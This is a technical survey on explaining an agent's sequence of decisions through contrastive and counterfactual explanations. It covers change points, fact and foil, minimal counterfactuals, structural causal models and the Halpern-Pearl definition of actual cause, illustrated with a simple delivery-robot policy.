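# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of an agent's sequence of decisions

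## What it means to explain a run of decisions

A contrastive explanation identifies why an artificial agent made one decision rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in circumstances that would have led the agent to decide differently. Both are easiest to understand for a system that makes a single decision, such as a program that accepts or rejects a loan application. Many agents instead make a long series of linked decisions, as when a robot crosses a building, a program plays a game, or a language model uses software tools to finish a task. One can explain such a series by finding the points at which the agent's decision changed, then giving for each change a fact that caused it and the smallest alteration to the circumstances that would have prevented it.

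### Agents, policies and runs

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, define an agent as a system that makes decisions autonomously to reach a goal. At every step the agent is in some state and takes some action. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, treat a state as a list of variables with a value for each, s = ⟨x₁, …, xₙ⟩, and count doing nothing as an action.

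The policy is the rule, written by a programmer or learned from experience, that turns what the agent has observed into its next action: aₜ = π(sₜ), where t is the step number. (Merhout and Inclezan instead use "policy" to mean a norm the agent ought to respect, such as a ban on understaffing a hospital shift.) A run, also called a trajectory, trace or history, is one recorded sequence of observations, internal states and decisions. Love and colleagues have their robot software log every action and every change in a state variable, because the software has to reconstruct the circumstances of a past decision before it can work out what different circumstances would have led to.

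Consider a delivery robot with a very simple policy:

- If the battery is below 30, charge.
- Otherwise, if the corridor is blocked, take the detour.
- Otherwise, continue.

The robot sets out with a battery level of 60. Its run has three steps.

| Step | Battery | Corridor | Decision | Battery cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | clear | continue | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | blocked | detour | 25 (continuing costs 10) |
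| 3 | 25 | clear | charge | the last leg, still ahead, costs 30 |

A change point is a step at which the agent's decision, or the part of its decision process in control, differs from the step before. This run has two change points: the robot switches from continuing to detouring at step 2, and from detouring to charging at step 3. The policy stays the same throughout, and only the line that applies changes.

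### Why single decisions are not enough

An explanation of step 3 alone would be that the robot charged because its battery stood at 25 and the policy calls for charging below 30. This is correct, but it leaves out how the battery got so low. The detour at step 2 used 25 of the robot's 50 units. If the robot had been able to continue instead, it would have reached step 3 with 40 units and no need to charge. So the robot's earlier decision helped create the situation in which it made the later one. This doesn't happen in the loan case, provided that rejecting one applicant doesn't affect the next applicant's income.

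In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues include this kind of dependence in their definition of sequential decision-making, in which an agent makes a series of related decisions over time and each may be influenced by earlier decisions, current observations or projected future states. They point out that early work on explainable AI concentrated on single-shot systems such as image classifiers, and that the resulting methods transfer badly to sequential decisions. Feature attribution, for instance, scores each input by how much it influenced an output. Applied to a trained game-playing agent, it may show which features of the screen influenced a particular move, but not how that move serves the agent's longer-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences.

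Baier and colleagues also distinguish three things a person might want explained: the sequence of decisions and what led to it, the algorithm that produced the decisions, and the environment as the agent models it. The method described here explains the sequence of decisions. Baier and colleagues list as an open question how to explain the change when an agent drops a plan it has begun to carry out and adopts another.

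### Fact and foil

The question "Why did the robot take the detour?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on what the asker expected the robot to do instead. The explanation needs to cover the corridor if they expected it to go straight on, or the battery if they expected it to stop and charge.

Psychologists and philosophers studied this ambiguity in human explanation well before computer scientists did. The social psychologist Hilton (1991), developing proposals Hesslow made in the 1980s, argues in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than". The person answering compares the case at hand with a contrast case and explains it by what differs between them, treating what they share as background. Hilton's example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the contrast is beating Japan by conventional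 means, the explanation is the number of lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. That the two countries were at war explains nothing, since they would have been at war either way. If the contrast is North Korea in 1951, the explanation might instead be that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies to fear.

The philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, made the same point using questions of the form "Why this rather than that?". An Indian peasant may explain a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government's failure to stock enough food. Both can be right, because the drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why the famine is in India rather than in some other country. Lipton concluded that a cause explains an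 event if it made the difference between that event and the alternative. He modelled this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic behind controlled experiments, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one.

The thing that happened is the fact, and the thing it is compared with is the foil. Love and colleagues write the question as why(A, B), with A for the fact and B for the foil, and they require that A and B concern the same variables and cannot both be true. One question about the robot is therefore:

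why(a₂ = detour, a₂ = continue)

The robot detoured rather than continuing because the corridor was blocked. Its battery level of 50 also contributed to the detour, since at a level of 20 it would have charged instead. But with the corridor blocked, no battery level would have made the robot continue, so the battery does not explain why it detoured rather than continuing. When the foil is charging, the explanation is that the battery was at 30 or above, and the state of the corridor does not explain why the robot did not charge.

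Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, did most to bring this work into AI. He surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from the social sciences, and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. His first main finding is that explanations are contrastive. This helps people who build explanation systems, because a full explanation of an event would have to cite all of its causes, whereas a contrastive one needs only the difference between fact and foil. Miller noted that most existing systems that took contrastive questions lost this advantage, because they gave complete explanations of both the fact and the foil and left the user to find the difference.

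Miller also distinguished the foil from the counterfactual. Some authors call the foil, which is another *outcome*, a "counterfactual", but in discussions of causation a counterfactual is a case in which the *cause* is absent. The rest of this report follows Miller and uses "counterfactual" only for the altered cause. For the robot at step 2, continuing is the foil and a clear corridor is the counterfactual.

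### Factual cause and minimal counterfactual

A factual cause is a condition that held in the run and brought about the decision being explained. At step 2, with c for the corridor:

c₂ = blocked, which brought about a₂ = detour

The simplest test of such a claim is the but-for test, which counts X as a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. The blocked corridor passes this test because, under the policy, a robot with 50 units of charge and a clear corridor would have continued. Harder cases need a more careful definition, but this one is enough for the robot's run for now.

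The idea of looking for the *smallest* change has a different origin, in data protection law. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, asked what people should be able to learn about automated decisions that affect them. They wanted explanations that would help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without having to convey the inner workings of a model that might have millions of variables. Their example is an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000.

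Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Usually, many different changes would produce the other score. For them, the ideal change is the smallest one, which describes what philosophers call the closest possible world in which the result is different. They also say that several varied counterfactuals are often more useful than the single closest one, and they leave open how to measure closeness.

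A minimal counterfactual for an agent's decision is, accordingly, the smallest alteration, by a stated measure, under which the agent would have decided otherwise. If x is the actual state, x′ an altered one, d the measure of distance and B the foil, it is:

the x′ that makes d(x, x′) smallest, subject to π(x′) = B

At step 3, the foil is continuing, and we measure changes in units of charge. The corridor is clear, so the robot would have continued at any battery level of 30 or more. The closest such level to its actual level of 25 is 30, so the minimal counterfactual raises the charge by 5 units.

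Other systems use a different kind of counterfactual. Merhout and Inclezan, who draw on both Hilton and Miller, built a program that explains the decisions of an agent scheduling hospital nurses. It supposes that the agent had acted differently and looks for undesirable results, such as a violated norm, that would have followed. It then explains the agent's actual decision as avoiding those results. A minimal counterfactual in the sense used here instead changes the conditions and examines what the agent would have done.

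Step 3 shows the difference. The robot charged because its battery, at 25, was below the policy's threshold of 30. The policy does not depend on the leg ahead, though whoever chose the threshold may well have had that leg in mind. Charging was also sensible, because the last leg needs a charge of 30. In Miller's terms, this second reason is a justification, which shows why a decision is good without necessarily describing how the agent reached it.

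### Models and interventions

Wachter and colleagues change one variable while holding the others constant, and their method needs no knowledge of how the variables affect each other. This works well enough within a single step of the robot's run, but not across steps, because a clear corridor at step 2 would have led to a different battery level at step 3. Following a change through the run requires a description of which variables depend on which.

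A structural causal model provides one. It is a set of variables with an equation for each, saying how other variables and outside noise fix its value. For any variable X:

X = f(the variables that directly affect X, outside noise)

Two equations are enough to model the robot. Its action depends on its battery level b and the state of the corridor c, so aₜ = π(bₜ, cₜ). Over the first two steps, its battery level depends on the previous level and the charge the last action used, so bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cost(aₜ). The initial charge and the state of the corridor come from outside the model, and once they are fixed, the run is fully determined. Love and colleagues make a similar assumption for their robots. They build the causal model automatically from the robot's behaviour tree, a branching control program common in robotics and computer games, and the designers' knowledge of the surroundings.

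An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever its usual causes, and lets the effects follow. The standard notation is:

Do(X = x)

Do(c₂ = clear) clears the corridor at step 2. The equations then give a decision to continue, a battery level of 50 − 10 = 40 at step 3, and a second decision to continue, which brings the robot to its destination with 10 units left. Do(b₃ = 30) overrides the battery equation at step 3 and leaves everything earlier unchanged, so the robot still meets a blocked corridor and takes the detour, then continues with 30 units of charge, 5 more than it would otherwise have had. Intervening also differs from observing, because a person who saw a level of 40 at step 3 could infer that the robot had not taken the detour, but would learn nothing about the earlier steps by setting the level to 40.

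### The paired account

Love and colleagues combine the two halves of the explanation in a pair, ⟨R, C⟩. R is a set of reasons, each a true statement that explains the fact. C is a set of counterfactuals, each a statement that is incompatible with one of the reasons and that would have led to the foil. Every reason must have at least one corresponding counterfactual. In their example, a robot runs a memory exercise in which a person must repeat a sequence of symbols. The person gets it wrong, and the robot ends the task. A caregiver asks why the robot did not repeat the sequence. The reason is that the robot estimated the person's frustration at 0.8, and the counterfactual is that it would have repeated the sequence if the estimate had been 0.7 or lower.

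A paired account extends this form to a whole run. It is a list with one entry for each change point, and each entry has the form:

(step, fact, foil, factual cause, minimal counterfactual)

The delivery robot's run has two entries. Step 1 has no entry because there is no earlier decision for it to differ from. In both entries, the foil is that the robot continues, because someone waiting for the parcel would have expected it to.

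| Change point | Fact | Foil | Factual cause | Minimal counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | detour | continue | the corridor was blocked | corridor clear, battery still 50 |
| Step 3 | charge | continue | the battery was at 25, below 30 | battery at 30, corridor still clear |

In ordinary language, the full account runs as follows:

> At step 2 the robot changed from continuing to taking the detour because the corridor was blocked. If the corridor had been clear, the robot would have continued. At step 3 the robot changed from taking the detour to charging because its battery was at 25, below the threshold of 30. If the battery had been at 30, the robot would have continued.

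## Which change is explained, and compared with what

At both change points in the delivery robot's run, the robot switched actions because a different line of its policy applied. Agents with more internal structure can also change while their action stays the same. To explain a change, we first need to know what changed, and then what to compare the new decision with.

### What can change between two steps

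Six things can differ from one step to the next:

- the action the agent takes
- the reason for an action that stays the same
- the plan or subtask the agent is carrying out
- the goal it is pursuing, or the priority it gives one goal over another
- its beliefs, meaning the information about itself and its surroundings on which it acts
- the policy, which changes if someone updates the software or if the agent goes on learning during the run

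These kinds of change are easy to confuse. For instance, an agent can move to a new action while following the same plan. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from a kitchen if it has a staff card, better free coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. If it chooses the kitchen, it gets a card, walks to the kitchen and gets the coffee, which are three different actions in one plan. An agent can also change its plan without changing its action. If the shop lies beyond the kitchen, an agent that decides halfway to the kitchen to go to the shop instead keeps walking.

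An agent's reason can also change while its action and plan stay the same. Suppose the delivery robot's policy is to take the detour whenever the corridor is blocked or the floor is wet. Between one step and the next, someone removes the obstruction and mops the floor, leaving it wet. The robot continues along the detour under the same rule. But before, it would have gone down the corridor if the obstruction had been gone, and now it would do so only if the floor were dry.

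It is hard to tell from an agent's behavior whether its goal has changed or only its plan. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a self-driving taxi that takes a longer route than its passenger expected because it is on its way to collect someone else. This taxi has a new goal, but to the passenger it looks the same as a taxi that has only changed its plan to go around a closed road.

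An apparent change of priority can be a change of belief. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, considers a self-driving car that is about to change lanes but brakes to a halt when another vehicle cuts in. Montese would like the car to explain that it first believed it could change lanes safely, then detected the other vehicle and "prioritised safety over lane-changing". But a car that had always ranked safety first would have braked at the same moment, because it no longer believed the two goals were compatible.

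A false belief is also easy to confuse with a change in policy. Suppose the delivery robot passes a charger with its battery at 25 and does not stop. Either its gauge wrongly reads 40, or somebody has lowered the charging threshold from 30 to 20. One can find out which by feeding the recorded readings into the old policy. The robot acted on a false belief if the old policy also has it continue, and the policy has changed if the old one has it charge.

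A change of one kind often causes a change of another. Gajcin and Dusparic, following earlier work by Dazeley and colleagues, list five things that can influence the decision of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards:

- the features of the state, as the agent perceives them
- its current goal
- its preference among objectives, such as speed and safety
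- unexpected outside events
- expectations, meaning the social, legal or ethical constraints on it

They point out that existing methods for generating counterfactuals for such agents alter only the state features. They also distinguish three things to explain: a single action, a plan and a whole policy. Combining these with the five influences gives fifteen forms of counterfactual, such as "had the agent been following a different goal, it would have chosen a different plan". Which form is useful depends on the person asking. A passenger is unlikely to ask why a car changed its steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it took one route rather than another.

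Goals appear in this list only as causes, but a change of goal may itself need explaining. Montese arranges the possible questions in levels, starting with the agent's actions, then its policy or plan, then its intentions and the priorities among its desires, and finally the designer's intentions. Each of these causes the one before it. When the taxi's goal, route and next turn all change at the same step, the new goal explains the other two changes. A paired account therefore needs only one entry for that step, and its fact should be the new goal.

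### Reading changes from a log

The most direct way to find change points is to have the agent's controller record its internal states, as Love and colleagues do with behaviour trees. If the delivery robot logs which line of its policy applies at each step, the log shows changes at steps 2 and 3.

Such a log can miss the switch from a blocked corridor to a wet floor, because the same line covers both, unless the robot also logs whether each condition holds. It can also contain too many entries. A log of the coffee agent's actions has a new entry at every step, even though the plan hasn't changed. More seriously, a log can only record what the controller represents explicitly. A neural network trained to play a game may have nothing labelled "goal" or "plan", in which case one has to infer the change points.

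### Splitting a run by causal model

In *Causal Explanations Over Time*, Dhami and Kersting (2025) divide a run into stretches and give each its own causal model. They demonstrate this on a simple computer game in which the player, Mario, tries to reach a goal with as many points as possible. Colliding with an enemy earns bonus points if Mario has already picked up a power-up, and otherwise ends the game. They program a "Killer" version of Mario to collect the power-up, attack the enemy and then run to the goal.

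They defined three contexts for this agent:

| What is still on the board | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| power-up and enemy | goes for the power-up |
| enemy only | goes for the enemy |
| neither | goes for the goal |

Dhami and Kersting recorded 500 games and used three statistical methods to learn a graph of causes for each context. To explain a decision, their program checks which objects are present, selects the matching graph, and turns its links into a sentence.

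The researchers defined the contexts by hand, using their knowledge of how the agent worked. The method therefore explains what the agent does on either side of a boundary but does not find the boundary, and it would miss a change in behaviour that happened while the same objects stayed on the board. The graphs also differ, for example on why Mario targeted the enemy from action 23 to action 28. All three give as reasons that Mario had been targeting the enemy one step earlier and had not collided with it. Two add that Mario had already collected the power-up, but the third omits this, although the attack depends on it. Having targeted the enemy one step earlier can explain why Mario kept to that target, but not why Mario chose it.

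The method does find one kind of change without help. A "sequence indicator" groups consecutive steps that have the same explanation and marks where the explanation changes. In an invented medical example, a patient called Hans has above-average nutrition two years in a row. The first year's result is explained by his age, despite poor nutrition the year before, and the second year's by both his age and his good nutrition the year before. The indicator therefore marks a change between the two years even though the result is the same. However, the method assumes linear effects, in which each extra unit of a cause adds the same amount to its effect. The delivery robot's threshold breaks this assumption, because a fall in the battery from 30 to 29 changes the decision but a fall from 50 to 40 does not.

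Statistical methods can also find boundaries that nobody specified in advance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applies change point detection to text from a language model. Change point detection is a family of methods for finding abrupt shifts in a series of measurements, which here are the probabilities of different outcomes at each token (a word or piece of a word). This shows where the likely outcome shifted, but not whether a belief, plan or goal shifted with it. Some changes also happen too gradually to have a single location.

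### Scoring steps for importance

Another approach is to look for the steps at which the most was at stake. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The classic measure of a state's importance is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, multiply this gap by a second factor. Of the factors they tried, an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal worked best. They average the product over the steps of each run, rank the runs, and take the best of the top-ranked ones. Then they return to each step of that run, forbid the action the agent took, and let the agent continue under its usual policy.

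In LunarLander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft, the five runs that ranked highest on the new measure averaged a reward of 207. The top five on the classic measure averaged 117, and all of them reached the 1,000-step limit. Every forced departure from the top-ranked run on the new measure lowered the reward, which is good evidence that the run was better than its neighbours. In Miller's terms, though, this evidence justifies the agent's choices but does not explain them. The measure also ranks whole runs, and Clifford F and colleagues leave finding critical states within a single run to future work.

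Even a perfect measure of importance would not find all the change points. Gajcin and Dusparic complain that summaries of an agent's most important states are not designed to find states in which the agent's goals change or an outside event upsets its plan. Important states also need not be change points. A robot crossing a narrow bridge has much to lose at every step, but may make the same decision throughout.

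Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr, in *Backward Explanations via Redefinition of Predicates*, measure importance relative to a condition d that holds at the end of the run, such as having won the game. The importance of an action is the probability that d will hold k steps later, minus the average of that probability over the other available actions:

imp(s, a) = P(d after k steps | a) − average over a′ ≠ a of P(d after k steps | a′)

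Calculating this exactly over a long run takes too much computing, so the method works backwards in short stretches. It finds the most important action in the last few steps, then identifies which features of the state just before that action made condition d likely. Those features become the new condition, and the method repeats the procedure on the stretch before.

In their example, Bob works, shops, watches TV, naps, eats, waters the plants and reads, and ends the day not hungry. The most important action in the last stretch is eating. Before he ate, Bob was hungry and had a full fridge, so this becomes the new condition, and the most important action for reaching it is shopping. The explanation is therefore that Bob is not hungry because he shopped and then ate. Bob changed what he was doing at every step, but the method keeps only two of the seven actions. They summarize well how he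 came to be fed, but they do not explain why he stopped watching TV.

The conditions can become too narrow as the method moves back. For an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake, the second new condition fixed the agent's position, its previous position and the location of a nearby hole, and no action in the preceding stretch scored above zero for reaching that condition. Saulières and colleagues also warn that each condition is only a possible cause of the next, so after a few steps the notion of causality becomes "highly diluted". The method also needs a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and the probability of each possible outcome of every action. Because it compares an action with the average of its alternatives, it does not show why the agent preferred that action to any particular alternative.

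### Inferring shifts of intention

When an agent's internals are out of reach, one can try to infer its goals from what it does. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, do this by counting. An observer describes each state in a few simple terms and records how often the agent takes each action in it, and how often each action leads to each new state. The observer then proposes desires the agent might have, such as delivering soup. A desire d consists of a desirable action and the set of states in which it is desirable. The agent's intention to fulfil it, from state s, is:

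I_d(s) = P(the agent reaches one of those states and takes that action, starting from s)

A sharp rise in one intention and a fall in another suggest a change of goal. This result depends on the observer, because only desires that someone has proposed can show up. The observer can look for stretches of behaviour with no apparent intention and propose new desires to explain them. The level of detail in the state descriptions also matters, because a more detailed description is more likely to be accurate but harder to understand.

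Montese identifies a further problem: the score mixes how strongly an agent pursues a desire with how easily it can fulfil it. Suppose a robot heads for a charger on 40% of its visits to either of two junctions. When it does, it reaches the charger half the time from the first junction and every time from the second. Its intention to charge is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 at the first junction and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 at the second. The score doubles even though the robot heads for the charger equally often from both. Montese is developing a remedy that also calculates a "potential intention", the highest score the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. In this example the potential intention is 0.5 at the first junction and 1 at the second, which shows that the difference in the score comes from the robot's surroundings.

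Methods that track moving objects face the same task. In *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025), four algorithms tried to infer the current goal of a target that headed for three goals in turn. All four identified the first goal. When the target switched, the two algorithms with a component for adapting to new goals detected the change, and the other two did not. *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026) handles switches by using only a recent window of observations. It also states that the same trajectory could come from different goals unless one knows how the agent weighs its costs and how it moves. If an agent adopts a new goal in the same direction as the old one, its movements don't show the change until the paths diverge. Any change point inferred from behaviour may therefore come later than the decision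 that caused it.

### The Difference Condition and two kinds of question

Even after a change point has been located, its explanation depends on the foil. Lipton's Difference Condition is a more exact form of his idea that an explanation cites what made the difference. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the actual history, in which Q did not happen. For the robot at step 2, a blocked corridor caused the detour. The corresponding event, absent from the run, is a clear corridor, which would have led the robot to continue.

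The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a slightly different test. He explained why he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, by citing an invitation from Monash University, because it would presumably not have been part of the history of a visit to the other places. Unlike Lipton's test, which considers only what actually happened, Lewis's requires imagining how the alternative would have come about.

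Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, turned the Difference Condition into a formal definition using structural causal models. He first separated two kinds of question:

- **Why P rather than Q?** The foil Q is hypothetical. It could have happened in the same situation instead of P, but did not.
- **Why P here but Q there?** Both P and Q happened, in two different situations. Miller follows the philosopher Ylikoski in calling Q a surrogate, because it stands in for a claim about what might have happened in the first situation.

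The second kind includes comparisons of one thing at two times, such as "Why did the robot charge at step 3 but take the detour at step 2?" The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber treat these comparisons as a separate type.

### Miller's definition and its corrections

For a "rather than" question, Miller's contrastive cause is a pair, ⟨X = x, X = y⟩, where X is one or more variables. It has to meet five conditions:

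1. X = x is part of a cause of the fact in the actual situation.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. Under some intervention, X = y would be part of a cause of the foil.
4. Every variable in X has a different value in x and in y.
5. X is as large as possible, so that adding another variable would break one of the conditions above.

Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders from their features. It classifies an image as a bee rather than a fly because the image shows a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly has no stinger and two wings. The program also uses the bee's six legs and five eyes to recognise it, but a fly has the same number of each, so the fourth condition excludes these features from the answer.

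For a "here but there" question, the third condition requires only that X = y was part of a cause of what happened in the other situation. No intervention is necessary because the surrogate actually occurred. Miller also gives a more general version in which the two situations can have different causal models, and the pair can then include a difference between their equations. This covers changes to the policy itself. If the robot charges at a battery level of 25 on Monday, someone then lowers the threshold to 20, and the robot continues at the same level on Tuesday, the difference is in π and not in any reading. The general version also allows P and Q to be the same, so it can explain why a result persisted although the model behind it had changed.

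Which causes the conditions accept depends on how the model describes the variables. The robot's battery was at 60 when it continued at step 1 and at 50 when it took the detour at step 2. Each level helped cause the decision at that step, and the two levels differ, so the conditions accept ⟨battery 50, battery 60⟩ as a contrastive cause of the change, alongside ⟨corridor blocked, corridor clear⟩. Yet the fall from 60 to 50 made no difference to what the robot did. If the model records only whether the battery is below 30, the conditions no longer accept a battery pair.

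Miller's step from causes to explanations has a separate problem. What counts as an explanation depends on what the listener already knows, and Miller took his conditions on that knowledge from a definition by Halpern and Pearl that Halpern later revised. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows that these conditions lead to strange results. In one example, lightning can start a forest fire, and so can a dropped match, but only if someone has also spilled benzine. The listener knows that lightning struck, and knows that if anyone dropped a match there was benzine on the ground. On Miller's definition, "someone dropped a match" and "nobody dropped a match" each explain why there was a fire rather than no fire, while the lightning is not part of any explanation.

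McAreavey and Liu propose two replacements, neither of which allows the absence of a match to explain the fire. The first uses Halpern's revised definition, which accepts both the match and the lightning but treats only the match as informative, because the listener already knows about the lightning. The second uses a definition by Borner, under which the match and the benzine are potential explanations and the lightning is an actual one. Under both, the fire still counts as an explanation of itself.

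They also show that Miller's definition and the two replacements share a template. In this template, a contrastive explanation consists of the variables whose values differ between part of an explanation of the fact and part of an explanation that the foil would have had under some intervention. Any fault in the underlying definition of explanation therefore carries over to the contrastive definition. The template matches the full definitions only if the fact and the foil cannot both be true in any situation the listener considers possible, an assumption Miller left implicit.

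### Two foils at one change point

Both of Miller's questions apply at a change point, because the new decision can be compared with the agent's previous decision or with another option it had at the moment of the change. This ambiguity is easy to miss at step 2 of the robot's run, because continuing was both the previous decision and the expected option. The two differ at step 3, where the previous decision was the detour and the expected option was to continue.

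| Question about step 3 | Difference | Smallest alteration that gives the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Why charge now but detour at step 2? | battery at 25 now, 50 then | none needed, since both decisions happened |
| Why charge rather than detour? | battery below 30, not 30 or above | battery at 30 and corridor blocked |
| Why charge rather than continue? | battery below 30, not 30 or above | battery at 30 |

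All three answers cite the battery, but they serve different purposes. Comparing the robot with itself one step earlier highlights the drop in charge, and so the detour, while comparing charging with continuing highlights the threshold. Raising the battery level to 30, or even back to 50, would not have made the robot repeat its previous decision, because the corridor was clear by step 3.

The previous decision is not always a sensible foil, even though it is always available as a surrogate. For agents whose programs consist of goals and the plans for reaching them, Winikoff requires a foil to be something the agent did not do but could have done instead of the fact. This means the program must contain a choice between two branches, one that can start with the fact and one that can start with the foil. The coffee agent walks to the kitchen and then gets coffee there. The question "why did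 it get coffee rather than walk to the kitchen?" fails the test because walking to the kitchen is an earlier part of the same plan, not an alternative to getting the coffee.

Winikoff treats the foil as a filter on a longer explanation. Without a foil, the answer to why the agent got its own staff card has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had a card of its own
- a staff card was available
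- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred using its own card to borrowing one
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If the question is why the agent got its own card rather than a colleague's, only two reasons remain: it had a card, and it preferred to use it. In a trial, Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive answers. The filter also removes the conditions for the agent's earlier actions, on the assumption that nothing surprised the person asking before the action in question. For the delivery robot, this would leave the detour out of an explanation of step 3.

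Hypothetical foils take more work to examine than surrogates, because with a surrogate both decisions are already in the log. According to *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), answering "why A rather than B?" about a plan usually requires generating a new plan that contains B and not A.

People often ask why an agent did something without mentioning a foil. In that case, Winikoff finds every valid foil and includes any reason that would appear in the answer for at least one of them. At step 2, the robot could instead have continued or charged, so the answer is that the corridor was blocked and the battery was not below 30. At step 3, it could have continued or taken the detour, and the answer for both foils is that the battery was below 30.

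## The factual cause of a change

Once the fact and the foil are settled, the next step is to find the factual cause. A log alone is not enough to identify it, because the log records everything that was true at the time, whether or not it affected the decision.

### The but-for test

The delivery robot charged at step 3, when its battery was at 25. To apply the but-for test, we change one condition of the run, use the causal model to work out what would have followed, and check whether the robot would still have charged. We assume that a detour at step 1 would have used 25 units, as the detour at step 2 did.

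| Condition in the run | Alteration | What would have followed | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| battery at 25 at step 3 | 30 | the robot continues | yes |
| detour at step 2 | continue | battery at 40, the robot continues | yes |
| corridor blocked at step 2 | clear | no detour, battery at 40, the robot continues | yes |
| battery at 60 at step 1 | 65 | battery at 30 after the detour, the robot continues | yes |
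| corridor clear at step 1 | blocked | two detours, battery at 10, the robot charges | no |
| corridor clear at step 3 | blocked | the robot charges | no |

The decision therefore has at least four causes, spread over all three steps. One of these results needs care, because altering the detour but not the corridor means supposing that the robot drove through an obstruction. The model permits this only because its equations record how much charge an action uses, not whether the action is possible.

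*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that the but-for test is well known to be inadequate as a definition of causation. In the usual counterexample, which *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) also uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so if she had not thrown. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

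### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition meant to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), and this modified version is given here.

Let M be the causal model, u the values of the outside noise, and φ the result we want to explain. (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the run that M and u produce. X can be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

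- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
- **AC2:** there is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
- **AC3:** no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2

AC1 requires that the cause and the result both occurred. It excludes an obstruction at step 3 as a cause of the robot's charging, because there was no obstruction at step 3.

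AC2 is a more flexible but-for test. While altering X, we may hold any other variables at the values they had in the run. In the bottle example, we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If Suzy then doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If W is empty, so that we hold nothing fixed, AC2 is the but-for test. The four robot conditions that passed that test therefore also satisfy AC2. The clear corridor at step 3 still fails, because the robot charges when the corridor is blocked, no matter which other facts we hold fixed.

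The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed W to take values it did not have in the run, so they needed a further condition to limit the resulting false causes. The modified version is stricter and needs no such condition. Halpern proved that any part of a cause under the modified version is also a cause under both earlier versions.

AC3 excludes unnecessary conditions from a cause. "Battery at 25" and "corridor clear" at step 3 together satisfy AC1 and AC2, since the robot would have taken the detour if the battery had been at 30 and the corridor blocked. But the battery level satisfies AC1 and AC2 alone, so the corridor is not part of the cause. When two conditions were each enough for the result, neither satisfies AC2 alone, and the cause is the pair. Halpern notes that what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause in this sense.

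The definition applies only to variables for which the model has an equation. The outside noise therefore cannot be a cause, and we can count the blocked corridor as one only if we give it a variable that copies its value from the noise. Modelling choices like this can change what counts as a cause. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, regard this dependence on the model as the definition's most severe problem, because nobody has settled what makes one model of a situation better than another.

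There is also no proof that the definition is correct. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), the Halpern-Pearl account is still the most influential, but researchers continue to find counterexamples and propose replacements, and some now think no single definition will cover every case.

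### Causes in a history of actions

Unlike a structural causal model, the situation calculus has built-in notions of time and action. It is a logic in which every change results from a named action, and a situation is the history of actions performed so far. Batusov and Soutchanski used it in 2018 to define achievement causes, the actions in a history that brought about a condition which was false at the start and true at the end.

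Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, present a version of this definition that works backwards. An action a is the primary cause of φ if φ was false just before a, true just after it, and true at every later point in the history. The earlier actions that made this possible are indirect causes. To find them, we replace φ with a new condition:

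Poss(a) ∧ After(a, φ)

The new condition is that a can be performed and that φ will hold afterwards. We then look for the action that made this condition true, and repeat until we find no more causes.

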